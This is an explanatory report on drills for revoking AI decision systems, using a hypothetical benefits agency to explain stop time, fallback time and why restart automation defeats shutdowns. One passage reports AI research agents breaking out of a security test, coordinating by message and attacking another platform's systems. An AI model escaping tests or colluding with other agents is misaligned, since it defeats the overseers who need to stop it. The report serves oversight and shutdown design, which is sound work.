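# Drills for switching off AI decision systems: time limits, failure rules and suspension

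## What a revocation drill tests

A revocation drill is a planned, timed and recorded exercise in which an institution takes an AI system out of use and measures how long the system continues to affect the institution's decisions. A bank, employer or public agency might run one on a system that decides, or comes close to deciding, who gets a loan, an interview or a payment. The method comes from disaster recovery, where organisations practise restoring a failed computer service, but in a revocation drill they practise removing one that is still running.

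A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system that decides 1,200 claims an hour, or one every three seconds. The system reads each application, compares it with tax and housing records, and approves it, refuses it or passes it to a caseworker. At 10:00 one morning, the responsible official learns that the system has been refusing eligible people with irregular earnings, and she orders a stop. A revocation drill tests what has to happen between her order and the last decision the system influences.

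Someone has to receive the order, check that the official has the right to give it and reach the engineer on duty. The engineer has to disable the model while claims keep arriving and a few hundred sit half-processed in a queue. The agency's software restarts any service that stops responding, so it may start the model again within a minute. The payment system also holds a list of the morning's approvals, the fraud team is working through the model's risk scores, and a print job will send out the day's refusal letters at 18:00. If the official gives the order at 10:00 and the engineer disables the model at 10:05, the system decides another hundred claims in between. Those claims are easy to count, but it is harder to spot a claim that the model refused at 9:50 and the print job turns into a letter at 18:00, eight hours after the official withdrew the system's authority.

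*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses dangers on a different scale, describes the same limit: disconnecting a model works well when it runs on known infrastructure, but may not halt the wider process once other people and systems have acted on its outputs. For software agents, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an "undo" by its consequences as well as its command, since cancelling a tool call does not remove data already copied. A revocation drill likewise measures the time until the effect ends, even if the command went through much earlier.

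### Revocation, suspension, retirement and override

An AI decision system is software with a learned model that makes or largely determines an institution's decisions about people, money or operations. "Largely determines" includes many systems that their owners call advisory. If a caseworker signs every refusal but nearly always follows the model's recommendation, the model is in effect deciding the claims, and the drill has to cover it. This common kind of deference is called automation bias, and Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, counts it among the reasons a human supervisor is a fragile safeguard.

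Revocation means withdrawing the system's authority to decide, together with the technical steps that make the withdrawal effective. Writers on the subject tend to treat these separately. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a contractual "kill switch" by which the user ends an AI agent's authority, as a principal ends an agency relationship at common law. Technical deprovisioning, the removal of the agent's access, is a separate measure. Legal revocation is attractive because it does not wholly depend on the software responding to a command. But if the benefits system refuses a claim at 10:30, half an hour after it lost its authority, the claimant may have a good argument that the refusal is void and still have no money for the rent.

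Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, draw the same distinction in robotics. They treat withdrawing authority and physically stopping as separate acts, because a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair may do harm by stopping. They acknowledge that their scheme has no empirical validation, and interrupting a benefits claim does not pose the same physical danger. Stopping partway through a batch of payments is a slightly closer comparison, and is reason enough to plan the order of the technical steps.

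In a revocation drill, suspension is a form of revocation that the institution intends to be temporary, with stated conditions for return to service. Eide and Holt instead treat the two as successive stages. Suspension lasts while an investigation runs, and revocation follows if the system cannot recover without retraining or hardware repairs. The engineers do much the same things on the day whether the revocation is temporary or not, but the institution has made different commitments about what happens afterwards.

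Retiring a system permanently takes longer, and an afternoon's drill tests little of the process. *AI Debris* (2026) sets out a retirement protocol that includes a signed withdrawal authorisation, an archive of the system's outputs and decision logs, and an assessment of whether staff have lost the judgement that the system displaced.

By contrast, a caseworker who overrides a single decision changes the outcome for one claimant and leaves the system running. Perez cites work by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price in which a person counts as "in the loop" if she can intervene in an individual decision; halting the system is a different power. At the benefits agency, a caseworker who overturns a wrong refusal every ten minutes corrects six decisions an hour out of 1,200.

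### The recovery time objective and its inversion

Business continuity planners already have terms for time limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest time a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources, and on the work they support, becomes unacceptable. The maximum tolerable downtime is the total time the system's owner will accept for an outage of the business process itself. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation can restore its data, so it reflects how much data the process can tolerate losing.

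The RTO normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff still have to clear the backlog after the system is restored. In a NIST example with notional figures, invoice processing can be down for 72 hours, while the servers and desktop computers have RTOs of 12 to 36 hours. *DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, has a separate term, work recovery time, for the time staff need to verify the system and its data.

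Stanford UIT's *UIT Annual Disaster Recovery Exercise* describes a typical disaster recovery drill. Once a year, the university's IT department simulates losing access to the main campus infrastructure, moves critical services to cloud environments, and times the recovery against its recovery time objectives (RTOs). It measures technical recovery and business-level validation separately, then combines the two, and completes a report within 14 days. FedRAMP's *Recovery Planning* (2026), part of the security rules for cloud providers that serve the US government, also requires providers to define their RTOs and keep testing their ability to recover.

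In all of this, the failure is that the system is unavailable, and the clock runs until it is back. In a revocation drill, the RTO is instead the longest time allowed between the revocation order and the point when the system no longer affects any decision.

The case for turning the RTO round is that AI systems can fail while they are still running. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes a credit model at a firm that gradually moves into a new customer segment. The model keeps scoring every application on time and every availability indicator stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well. A tolerance that counts only hours of outage never registers a breach, because the service was "continuously available and continuously wrong". Shelby proposes extending the tolerance to correctness, so that the firm decides beforehand how bad the outputs may get before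 it treats the model as failed and switches to something else. The example is stylised and comes without data on how often such failures occur. But if a model can fail while still running, the firm needs to know how long it will keep running after somebody has noticed the failure, which an ordinary RTO does not measure.

Spare copies, automatic restarts and failover to a second site all shorten an ordinary recovery, but any of them can lengthen a revocation. A technical team with an excellent record in disaster recovery exercises may therefore do badly in its first revocation drill, partly because of these same features.

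### Stop time and fallback time

The drill measures two times, both starting from the revocation order. Stop time runs until the system no longer affects any decision, and the institution compares it with the RTO. Fallback time runs until the fallback, the manual or simpler process that carries the service while the system is off, delivers a defined minimum of service. Fallback time resembles the ordinary RTO more closely than stop time does. *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*, from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), gives one definition under which an organisation must restore a business process and reach "a stated service level" within the period, which is very nearly what a fallback has to do.

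An institution can meet its limit for stop time but miss its limit for fallback time. Suppose the benefits agency allows 30 minutes for the stop and eight hours for the fallback, by which time caseworkers must be deciding at least 150 urgent claims an hour. In the first drill, the engineers end the system's last influence on any claim at 10:20, within the limit. However, the caseworkers who used to decide claims by hand have moved to other posts, and the paper procedure predates two changes in the rules, so the agency doesn't reach 150 claims an hour until the third day. In a real revocation, people with urgent claims would have spent those days without any decision.

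Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if an organisation has documented it but not resourced it. Human review counts only if the organisation staffs it, keeps people who can do the work without the AI, and exercises it often enough to keep it viable. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces a rules engine for monitoring transactions with a learned model and then decommissions the engine. The firm no longer has a fallback, though its register may still list one.

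In a second drill the agency has learned that lesson, and caseworkers are deciding 150 claims an hour by noon. But their screens still show the model's score beside every claim that arrived before 10:00, and most of them follow it. Nobody removes the scores until 19:00. The fallback time of two hours passes, but the stop time of nine hours fails badly. To an outsider, the agency would seem to have switched smoothly to human judgement, and a team that timed only the return of service would have recorded a success.

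### Authority to stop and ability to stop

Most institutions can produce a document naming the person who may order a system out of use, which is evidence of the institution's rules. Perez separates four things that a stop depends on: the technical means of interruption, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and a settled view of whose knowledge counts. Any of these can be present without the stop happening. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, became caught in the steps, and died ten days later. Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although any of them had the authority to do so.

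Perez also had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical means of intervening but nobody had clear authority to use it. The finding about what was missing needs some caution, because the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved their disagreements, and because the database holds only harms that became public. Even so, a benefits system has more in common with risk scoring than with robots. Clear authority may therefore be what is missing, which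 is a good reason to begin the drill with the official giving the order as she would on a real day, rather than with an engineer already at the keyboard.

An organisation can also keep the authority to stop using a system after it has lost the practical means to do so. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) separates two conditions for revising a commitment to a technology: evidence must be able to reach a body with the power to require a correction, and a workable alternative must still exist. A government that wants to leave its cloud provider may meet the first condition but not the second. It keeps full legal jurisdiction over the service, but leaving might require it to rewrite applications, transfer large datasets, replace identity and monitoring services, and retrain staff. An agency that hires its decision system from a supplier can end up in much the same position even if its contract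 is sound.

Technical documentation is not much better evidence than legal authority. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examines public reports on 50 harnesses and runtimes, the software in which AI agents run, and finds most kinds of recovery mechanism widely documented. Of 128 reports of a mechanism in real use, 19 describe full recovery of the run, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure, while 10 are unclear. Resuming from a saved checkpoint succeeded fully in only one of 27 reports. These proportions are not failure rates, because people seldom report publicly on a mechanism that worked, and restoring an agent's run is a different task from stopping a benefits system. The reports do show that a documented mechanism can still fail when somebody needs it.

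The benefits agency therefore needs to measure how long it takes to stop the system and attach consequences to the result. It sets a time limit beforehand, based on the harm that further wrong decisions would do. In the drill, the official gives the order and observers record the stop time and the fallback time. Isolation cuts the system off from incoming data and from the automation that would redeploy it. Propagation extends the stop to every connected system that receives the model's outputs or acts on its authority, such as the payment system and the print job. If a system fails two consecutive drills, the failure rule requires the agency to suspend it until it meets the stated conditions for return. Caseworkers run the service in the meantime. Current law requires only parts of this, at most. Among forty AI governance instruments, Perez found none with a complete account of how to coordinate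 a stop or when operation may resume.

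## Setting the time limit and running the drill

The benefits agency allows 30 minutes for the stop. It starts from the number of wrong decisions it can tolerate and calculates how much time is left before that number is reached when the official gives the order. A limit based on the engineers' estimate of what they could manage would be unrelated to the harm to claimants.

### From tolerable harm to a time limit

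UK financial regulation offers a precedent by requiring firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. As Shelby describes the rule, the tolerance can limit either the duration or the extent of a disruption. For a system that keeps running while it fails, the number of wrong decisions is a natural measure of extent.

Suppose the agency's system makes 1,200 decisions an hour and a fault makes 10% of them wrong. That is 120 wrong decisions an hour, or two a minute. If the agency will tolerate 200 wrong decisions from any one fault, it has 100 minutes between the start of the fault and the last decision the system affects.

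The engineers do not get all 100 minutes, because somebody first has to notice the fault and decide what to do. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) adds up the delays for detection, notification, assessment and stopping. In its model of AI-assisted payments, a supervisor who monitors the system counts as a control over a payment only if the four delays together fit between the event that calls for intervention and the moment the bank commits the payment. The agency can add up the same delays, but it needs a different deadline because it is trying to limit the total effect of a fault rather than stop a single payment.

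Say the fault begins at 8:50. Monitoring picks it up at 9:30, after 40 minutes, and the alert reaches the duty manager at 9:40. He spends 20 minutes checking a sample of refusals and takes the result to the official, who orders the stop at 10:00. By then the system has made 140 wrong decisions. The agency can tolerate another 60, and at two a minute they will take 30 minutes. As a formula:

RTO = H ÷ (v × e) − (d + n + a)

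H is the number of wrong decisions the agency will tolerate, v is the number of decisions a minute, e is the share that the fault makes wrong, and d, n and a are the minutes that detection, notification and assessment take. The formula assumes that each wrong decision does its harm at once and that the fault continues at the full rate until the stop is complete. The second assumption usually overstates the harm a little, because new decisions end when the engineers disable the model.

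| Case | Wrong decisions an hour | Minutes allowed from start of fault | Minutes gone before the order | Minutes left for the stop (RTO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 120 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1,500 claims an hour | 150 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 2,400 claims an hour | 240 | 50 | 70 | None (20 too late) |
| Detection takes 60 minutes | 120 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Notification takes 60 minutes | 120 | 100 | 120 | None (20 too late) |
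| Fault affects 5% of decisions | 60 | 200 | 70 | 130 |

The time limit is very sensitive to claim volume. Above roughly 1,700 claims an hour, the agency has used up its tolerance by the time the official gives the order. At 2,400 an hour, the tolerance runs out at 9:40, just as the alert reaches the duty manager, and no engineer could stop the system in time. The agency would have to detect the fault sooner or slow the system down.

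An hour's delay in notification is quite possible. A checklist from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, includes the question of whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. An agency that has measured only weekday responses may have a time limit that is unsuitable for weekends, although having fewer decisions at weekends might make up for some of the delay.

Detection time is harder to shorten, because a drifting model causes no outage. Shelby recommends monitoring the distribution of the model's inputs and testing its outputs against cases with known answers. This is more difficult when an outside supplier runs the model and may change the version without notice. Small faults take longer to cause harm, but they are also much harder to see. A fault that affects 2% of decisions would take more than eight hours to produce 200 errors. If a weekly quality check catches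 it after three days of round-the-clock operation, the system will already have made more than 1,700 wrong decisions.

The inputs should therefore come from slow days as well as typical ones. If detection usually takes 40 minutes but sometimes takes 65, the system will have made 250 wrong decisions on a slow day even if staff stop it within the 30-minute limit. Kurz and colleagues call for a margin where the timing is uncertain. They tested their rule with constructed timings, not with staff at work. They say that detection, handover and stopping would have to be observed under a real workload to find out whether people can meet the rule.

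The figure of 200 is a judgement, and the arithmetic cannot make it more accurate. The agency might base it on the number of claims that caseworkers can reopen and correct before the next payment date. It might also count a wrongly refused housing payment as several minor underpayments. The agency should settle the number before anyone measures a stop time. Otherwise, if a stop takes 45 minutes and lets through 230 wrong decisions, the agency will be strongly tempted to raise the limit to fit the result.

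### Slowing or holding decisions

Some systems act too fast for any supervisor to intervene. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company. One requirement it derives is that detection and intervention must be faster than the system's own operation for any action that matters to safety. The sensible reading is that people must be able to detect and stop such an action before it takes effect.

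The benefits system makes a decision every three seconds, so the agency cannot meet that requirement for decisions that take effect immediately. In such cases, Carlucci and colleagues propose slowing the system down, or holding back its outputs, until oversight can keep up. They derived these requirements by analysing published descriptions of AI companies' safeguards and did not test them in a working organisation. Where the material they drew on gave a figure, human review came about 30 minutes after the agent had finished, and the benefits system decides 600 claims in that time.

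If the agency's software halves the processing rate as soon as monitoring raises an alarm at 9:30, the system makes only one wrong decision a minute from then on. By 10:00 it has made 110 in total, and the engineers have 90 minutes to stop the system instead of 30. However, the queue grows by 600 claims an hour while the rate is halved, even when the alarm is false.

Delaying decisions before they take effect suits those that are hard to reverse, such as payments. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example from a blockchain, where time is measured in blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions. An AI agent submits a $50,000 trade that cannot take effect for 64 blocks. The agent's owner revokes its authority five blocks later. The revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so it is final around block 25 and the trade fails. If she had waited until block 50, the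 revocation would have become final around block 70, and the trade might have gone through first. The delay therefore has to exceed the time a revocation takes, with a margin, and basing it on the average revocation time is not enough.

The owner in this case also had to notice the problem by about block 44, so a hold has to be long enough to cover detection and assessment too. At the benefits agency, the four delays total 100 minutes. If the payment system holds every approval for two hours, the first wrong payment, approved at 8:50, will go out at 10:50. Engineers who finish the stop by 10:30 can still cancel that payment if the stop covers held payments as well as the model.

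Most claimants would not notice two extra hours in a process that takes days, but someone waiting for an emergency payment would. For those payments, requiring a caseworker's approval may be better than a hold. Refusals already have an accidental hold, because the letters do not go out until 18:00.

### Scope, scenario and authority

Before the drill, the agency lists every place where the system can affect a claim: the model, the queue, the caseworkers' screens, the payment system, the fraud team's risk scores and the print job. It then fixes the list so that nobody can drop an awkward entry on the day.

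Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) take the same precaution in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, which deals with AI agents that reach files and databases through gateways, control points that allow or refuse each action. Before a test begins, they fix which gateways it covers, which actions it will attempt and how long the observation period will last. The result applies only within those limits, so a gateway left off the list may still allow the actions. If the agency leaves the fraud team out of its drill, it can accurately report a pass while the scores remain in use.

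The agency also prepares fictitious claims, marked so that staff can remove them later, and sends some through every place on the list. Some are already in the queue when the order comes, and others arrive afterwards. Without them, an observer who sees no payments from the system after 10:30 might not know whether it has stopped or simply had no claims to pay in that half-hour.

The scenario specifies the fault, the time of day and the people on duty. It should present evidence that would exist on a real day, such as a monitoring alert and a batch of odd refusals, without stating that the model is faulty, so that the drill tests whether the official can reach that conclusion. In Kurz and colleagues' model, monitoring counts as human control only if the supervisor currently has the power to stop the system, staff are available, and the supervisor has enough information.

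The procedure names the official and a deputy, and sets out how engineers check that an order is genuine. The drill includes this check, so if the engineer has to call the official back on a known number, he does so even if he can see her in the next room.

### Starting and ending the clock

The clock starts when an authorised official issues the order in the form that the procedure requires. If the official sends the order at 10:00 to a mailbox that the engineer opens at 10:12, those 12 minutes count towards the stop time. Any time spent checking that the order is genuine also counts. If somebody without authority tells the engineers to stop, the observer notes the time, but the clock starts only when an authorised official issues the order.

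This rule has a weakness, because the stop time doesn't include any time an official spends hesitating. Carlucci and colleagues identify a scenario of procedural delay, in which the person in charge correctly sees that the system must stop but the organisation takes so long to decide that stopping no longer helps. The observer should therefore also record when monitoring raised the alarm, when the alert reached someone, and when the assessment ended. If the assessment takes 35 minutes instead of 20, only 15 minutes remain for the stop, so the 30-minute limit is out of date even if the engineers passed the drill.

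To end the clock, the observer looks at each place on the list and finds the last moment when the system's output affected a decision there. The stop time runs from the order to the latest of these moments. In the agency's first drill they might be:

| Place | Last influence after the order |
|---|---|
| Model | Decides its last claim at 10:05 |
| Queue | Releases its last half-processed claim at 10:09 |
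| Payment system | Sends the last payment that the model approved at 10:14 |
| Fraud team | Opens its last case on the basis of a risk score at 10:17 |
| Caseworkers' screens | Show a score during a decision for the last time at 10:20 |
| Print job | None: engineers remove the refusal letters before 18:00 |

The stop time is 20 minutes, but nobody can know this at 10:20, since a forgotten path might still produce a letter in the evening. The observer has to wait until the slowest known path has had time to run, which at the agency means shortly after the print run at 18:00. The observer therefore announces the stop time more than eight hours after the order.

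Payments need particular care because one payment produces several timestamps. Suppose the model approves a payment at 9:58, the payment system sends it at 10:04, and the bank confirms it at 10:40. The time of the system's influence is 10:04, because the agency still controlled the payment then. The 10:40 confirmation only records what has already happened. For the same reason, Kurz and colleagues recommend separately observing the withdrawal of authority, the commitment of the payment, its dispatch and its outside effect.

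They also compared two ways of checking authority on 144 constructed payment histories. The rules forbade release in 123 of them. Software that rechecked authority at the moment of commitment released none of these payments, while software that relied on the state at the earlier assessment released 23. A payment system that checks authority only when the model approves a claim will similarly go on paying already approved claims after the order.

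A payment that left before 10:00 does not count towards the stop time, because the drill measures how long the system continues to have new effects. The agency may need to recover the money, but that is separate work. Measuring the stop time accurately depends on clocks that agree. Liu and colleagues kept 16 computers within 10 milliseconds of one another. The agency's clocks don't need to agree that closely, but if the payment system's clock runs five minutes slow, a payment that leaves at 10:33 will appear in its log at 10:28, inside the limit.

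### What an observer must see before declaring a pass

An engineer's console may show that the system has accepted the cancellation, that its process has ended, and that its access token, the digital pass it presents to other systems, is no longer valid. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which all three are true but the work continues. Before the shutdown, the agent had placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. Another worker can pick up the message and complete the transaction without further input from the agent.

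In the small test suite, an already scheduled effect got through in all three runs that relied on cancelling the task or withdrawing its authority at the source. It was blocked in the four runs that also had a barrier at the point where the effect would occur. The suite used no real outside providers, but the same thing can happen at the benefits agency whenever the payment system holds approvals from earlier in the morning.

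Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages, which translate fairly easily to the agency:

| Stage | In Liu and colleagues' system | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer records the revocation | The official's order is on record |
| C1 | The sender queues the message | The order waits to go out to connected systems |
| C2 | The receiver acknowledges it | The payment team's software confirms arrival |
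| C3 | The receiver checks and stores it | The order is in the payment team's system |
| C4 | Every gateway installs the refusal | Every place on the list refuses the model's outputs |
| C5 | No forbidden effect occurs in the observation period | No payment, letter or decision relies on the model |

They treat the revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between are evidence of progress.

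To see how misleading that progress can be, they built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed revocations on to four gateways. They then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender had no sign of trouble, but its four gateways let through all 112 actions assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second, separately built installation. With the link working, no action got through. The share that got through depends on how the researchers distributed the actions, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. The test does show that half the gateways can keep letting actions through even when the receivers have acknowledged every revocation.

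They repeated the comparison with an AI agent that chose its own next steps. After all the gateways had received the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later attempts. With one path blocked, 344 calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases. Confirmation from the gateways is better evidence than an acknowledgement, but it can still mislead. In an audit of eight cases, accepting C3 as completion produced seven false passes, and accepting C4 produced five.

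The researchers judged effects by checking the files and databases directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies. The agency's observer should do the same with the payment ledger, the outgoing letters and the case files. She also needs to rule out an ordinary breakdown. If the payment system crashes at 10:10, payments based on the model will stop, but not because of the revocation. To check for this, she can send through some claims that caseworkers have decided by hand, which should still produce payments while the model's do not. The same check can show whether the engineers stopped work that had valid authority from somewhere else, which Zhu and Wang also count as an error.

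Before declaring a pass, then, the observer must have seen all of the following:

- Every place on the list refuses the system's outputs.
- Every test claim has a known outcome, confirmed in the ledger, letters or case file.
- The system's last influence on any decision falls within the RTO.
- Claims that caseworkers decide still go through.
- The observation period has run its full length.

If the system influences a decision at 10:34, the agency has failed the drill, even if an engineer closes the path a minute later. In Liu and colleagues' monitoring software, a late confirmation can likewise show further progress but cannot erase a violation.

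Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the revoked authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or there is too little evidence to tell. They never let a timeout turn either of the last two into a success. If the payment log has a gap between 10:25 and 10:40, the agency does not know whether it passed the drill and should record the result as unknown.

### Restoration and the written record

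The system normally stays off until the observation period ends. An agency that cannot wait until the evening may restart it earlier, but only if each payment and letter is marked with the time of the decision behind it. Otherwise the observer cannot distinguish a letter that the stop should have blocked from one that the model produced after the restart.

The official authorises the restart, and the engineers check that the same version of the model is running with the same settings. They remove the test claims and compare the queue with the caseworkers' files, because a claim that a caseworker decided at 14:00 may still be in the model's queue. Without that comparison, the claimant could receive two decisions or two payments.

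If the engineers repair a missed path that day, they can run the test claims through it again before going home. Liu and colleagues did much the same after each faulty run. They reopened the blocked link, waited for the missing confirmations, and repeated the actions, which then had no effects. The repeat is useful evidence about the repair, but it does not change the result of the drill.

The record should allow someone who was not there to work out the stop time independently. It contains:

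- the list of places, the scenario, the RTO and the calculation behind it, all dated before the drill
- the version of the model and its settings
- the wording of the order, who gave it and who received it
- the time of every action, and the last influence at each place
- the evidence for each outcome, including any gaps
- the fallback time and the number of claims left waiting
- the verdict, the faults found, the person responsible for each repair and the date of the retest.

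Kurz and colleagues would keep both times when an event took effect at one time and entered the log at another. For example, an order that the official gives by telephone at 10:00 may not reach the ticketing system until 10:08. If the agency keeps only the second time, its response will appear eight minutes faster than it was.

### Discussion, simulation and live stop

An institution can run the same procedure as a tabletop discussion, a simulation or a live stop, with or without warning its staff of the date.

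| Type of drill | What it can reveal | Cost | Risk to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop discussion | Unclear authority, missing contacts, forgotten uses of the outputs | An afternoon of several people's time | None |
| Simulation | Measured technical times, including under faults too dangerous to try on the real service | Building a copy and keeping it up to date | Low, if the copy cannot reach real claimants |
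| Announced live stop | How the real connections and the fallback behave | Interrupted work and a backlog | Moderate; staff are ready to intervene |
| Unannounced live stop | All of this, plus the time it takes to find people and persuade them that the order is real | A backlog, and more planning behind the scenes | Highest |

In a tabletop discussion, the people who would carry out the stop talk through it step by step. With little effort, they can learn that the official's deputy left in March, or that the fraud team copies its risk scores into a spreadsheet every morning. They cannot measure the stop time this way, because an engineer who says that disabling the model takes five minutes is giving an estimate, though it may well be right. The SANS Institute's checklist makes the same distinction in a question about when an organisation last replaced all its credentials "for real rather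 than on paper".

A simulation replaces the estimate with a measurement. The team can block a link, restart the model halfway through the stop, or leave payments queued at the worst moment, because no real money moves. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which was a simulation of this kind, the actions that got through wrote harmless files and database rows that the researchers could reverse. The copy probably won't include the fraud team's spreadsheet, so a simulation is better at finding slow technical connections than human habits.

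A live stop does reveal the spreadsheet, often because someone rings to ask where the morning's scores are, but it also delays thousands of claims. If the agency keeps the system off from 10:00 to 18:30, about 10,200 claims arrive. Caseworkers who start at noon and decide 150 an hour get through 975 of them, which leaves more than 9,000 people waiting. If the restarted system can process 300 more claims an hour than arrive, it will need about 31 hours to clear the backlog.

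That could easily do more harm than the fault in the scenario, so a first live stop should probably cover only one region or a tenth of the claims. A stop on a Sunday night would be even less disruptive, but the agency would learn less about Monday morning volumes and staffing.

Warning staff before a live stop makes it safer, but the drill then measures how fast a prepared team can act. The engineer is already at the keyboard, the official is holding the phone, and someone may have cleared the queue beforehand. An unannounced drill includes the time it takes to find people and convince them. However, after several surprise drills, staff may mistake a real order for another drill. A few people therefore need to know in advance, and they need an agreed phrase that ends the exercise at once if a real incident begins.

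Announcing the week of a drill but not the hour is a reasonable compromise for most agencies. It makes sense to begin with a discussion, fix the problems it reveals, and attempt a live stop only after a simulation has met the time limit. The record should always name the type of drill, since a 25-minute unannounced live stop may be a better result than a 12-minute announced simulation.

### Proof drills and stand-down drills

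Two proposals from 2026 share parts of this design. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March), the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly practise reconstructing a single decision. A team picks a recent case that an AI system influenced and assembles a file that an outside reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file contains a timestamped record of the inputs, the outputs and any changes people made. It also identifies the version of the system in use at the time, the information that shaped the outcome, and the person responsible for reviewing it.

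Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for some workflows and adjusting it according to risk. If the team cannot produce the file in time, he treats the failure as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing, and the team should repair the control and retest it.

A proof drill examines a past decision and leaves the system running, so an agency could reconstruct any refusal within the hour and still have no way to prevent the next one. But it does practise record-keeping that a revocation drill tends to neglect. After a real stop, the agency needs this kind of record to find and correct up to 200 wrong decisions. One case in 72 hours is a slow pace to practise at, and a team that can assemble one file by hand may struggle with 200.

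The stand-down drill is closer to revocation. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published by Homeland Security Newswire in November, describes a test for AI agents, which can use software tools on their own. The organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article argues that organisations should not give an agent access to systems until they are sure the agent will stop.

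It also insists on testing agents in teams, citing a July incident in which OpenAI's research agents broke out of a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could have missed this coordination. The benefits agency's revocation drills involve a single model, but an institution that uses several cooperating agents would need to stop them together.

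Access and activity are sensible things to check, and an observer can often check them within minutes. But the article's test has no time limit, so an agent that takes three hours to stand down still passes. The test also covers only the agent. At the benefits agency, the model would pass at 10:05, when its access and activity end. The payment system would still be holding the morning's approvals, the refusal letters would still be queued for 18:00, and nobody would have checked whether any caseworker was ready to take over.

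## Cutting off data and automatic deployment

Before its first live drill, the benefits agency rehearses the stop on a copy of the system, with fictitious claims arriving at the normal rate and the usual fault making 10% of decisions wrong. The official gives the order at 10:00. An engineer shuts down the model at 10:02 and checks the servers at 10:03. No copy of the model is running and the system is issuing no decisions, so she records a stop time of two minutes and the team moves on.

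Every ten minutes, a release tool compares the service with its approved configuration, which specifies three running copies of the model. At 10:07 it finds none running, so it starts three.

By then 100 claims have collected in the queue. The model can decide 25 claims a minute while 20 arrive, so it clears the backlog by 10:27. By 10:30, when the time limit expires, it has decided all 560 claims that arrived after the shutdown and got 56 of them wrong. With the four wrong decisions from the first two minutes, the total is 60, the same as if nobody had given the order, but the record still shows a pass.

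### Why the model comes back

Large services usually run under deployment automation, which is software that builds, releases, restarts and scales programs without a person starting each step. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source tool for running programs across many servers, works from a declared state such as "three copies of this program". If a copy crashes or an engineer ends it on purpose, Kubernetes starts a replacement, because either way one copy is missing.

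The engineer in the rehearsal knew this and set the declared number to zero, so the restart tool did not start the service again. She had forgotten that the release tool keeps its own record of the service's intended settings and corrects any difference.

A model that has been switched off can return to service in several other ways. Stopping it makes work pile up, which causes a scaling tool to add copies. A release pipeline may redeploy the whole service when a developer corrects a spelling mistake on a form. At noon, a scheduled job recalculates the fraud team's risk scores using its own copy of the model, which it loads from storage. On Sundays, another job retrains the model and installs the new version if it performs well enough. If the agency has a second site for emergencies, that site may take over when the main one stops responding. Undecided claims remain in the queue, where the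 first copy to return can process them.

Each of these tools was a sensible addition at the time, but together they can easily leave an agency with five ways to start a model and only one documented way to stop it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes this kind of accumulation, where organisations hand over control through a series of small efficiency gains, including automatic retries and automatic credential renewal. Its model is theoretical, and the paper mainly covers much larger transfers of power than a restart tool.

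AI agents have similar features. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* sorts recovery mechanisms into eight classes, two of which continue an interrupted job: resuming from a saved checkpoint and retrying after a timeout. An engineer revoking an agent has to disable both. She also has to deal with the harness, which connects the model to its tools, because, as Homeland Security Newswire points out, an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

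The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this problem in interim advice on AI agents, published on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need to restrict network access quickly and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the underlying model.

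The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes. The benefits model has a fixed task and little autonomy, but the point about the process applies to any model that other software can restart.

### The isolation sequence

Isolation therefore has to cut off the incoming cases and the automation as well as the model. In the agency's first live drill, this takes the engineers 16 minutes, including the time to check that the order is genuine.

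| Step | Time | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new decisions at the gateway | 10:05 | New approvals, refusals and referrals | The model, half-processed claims, and jobs that bypass the gateway |
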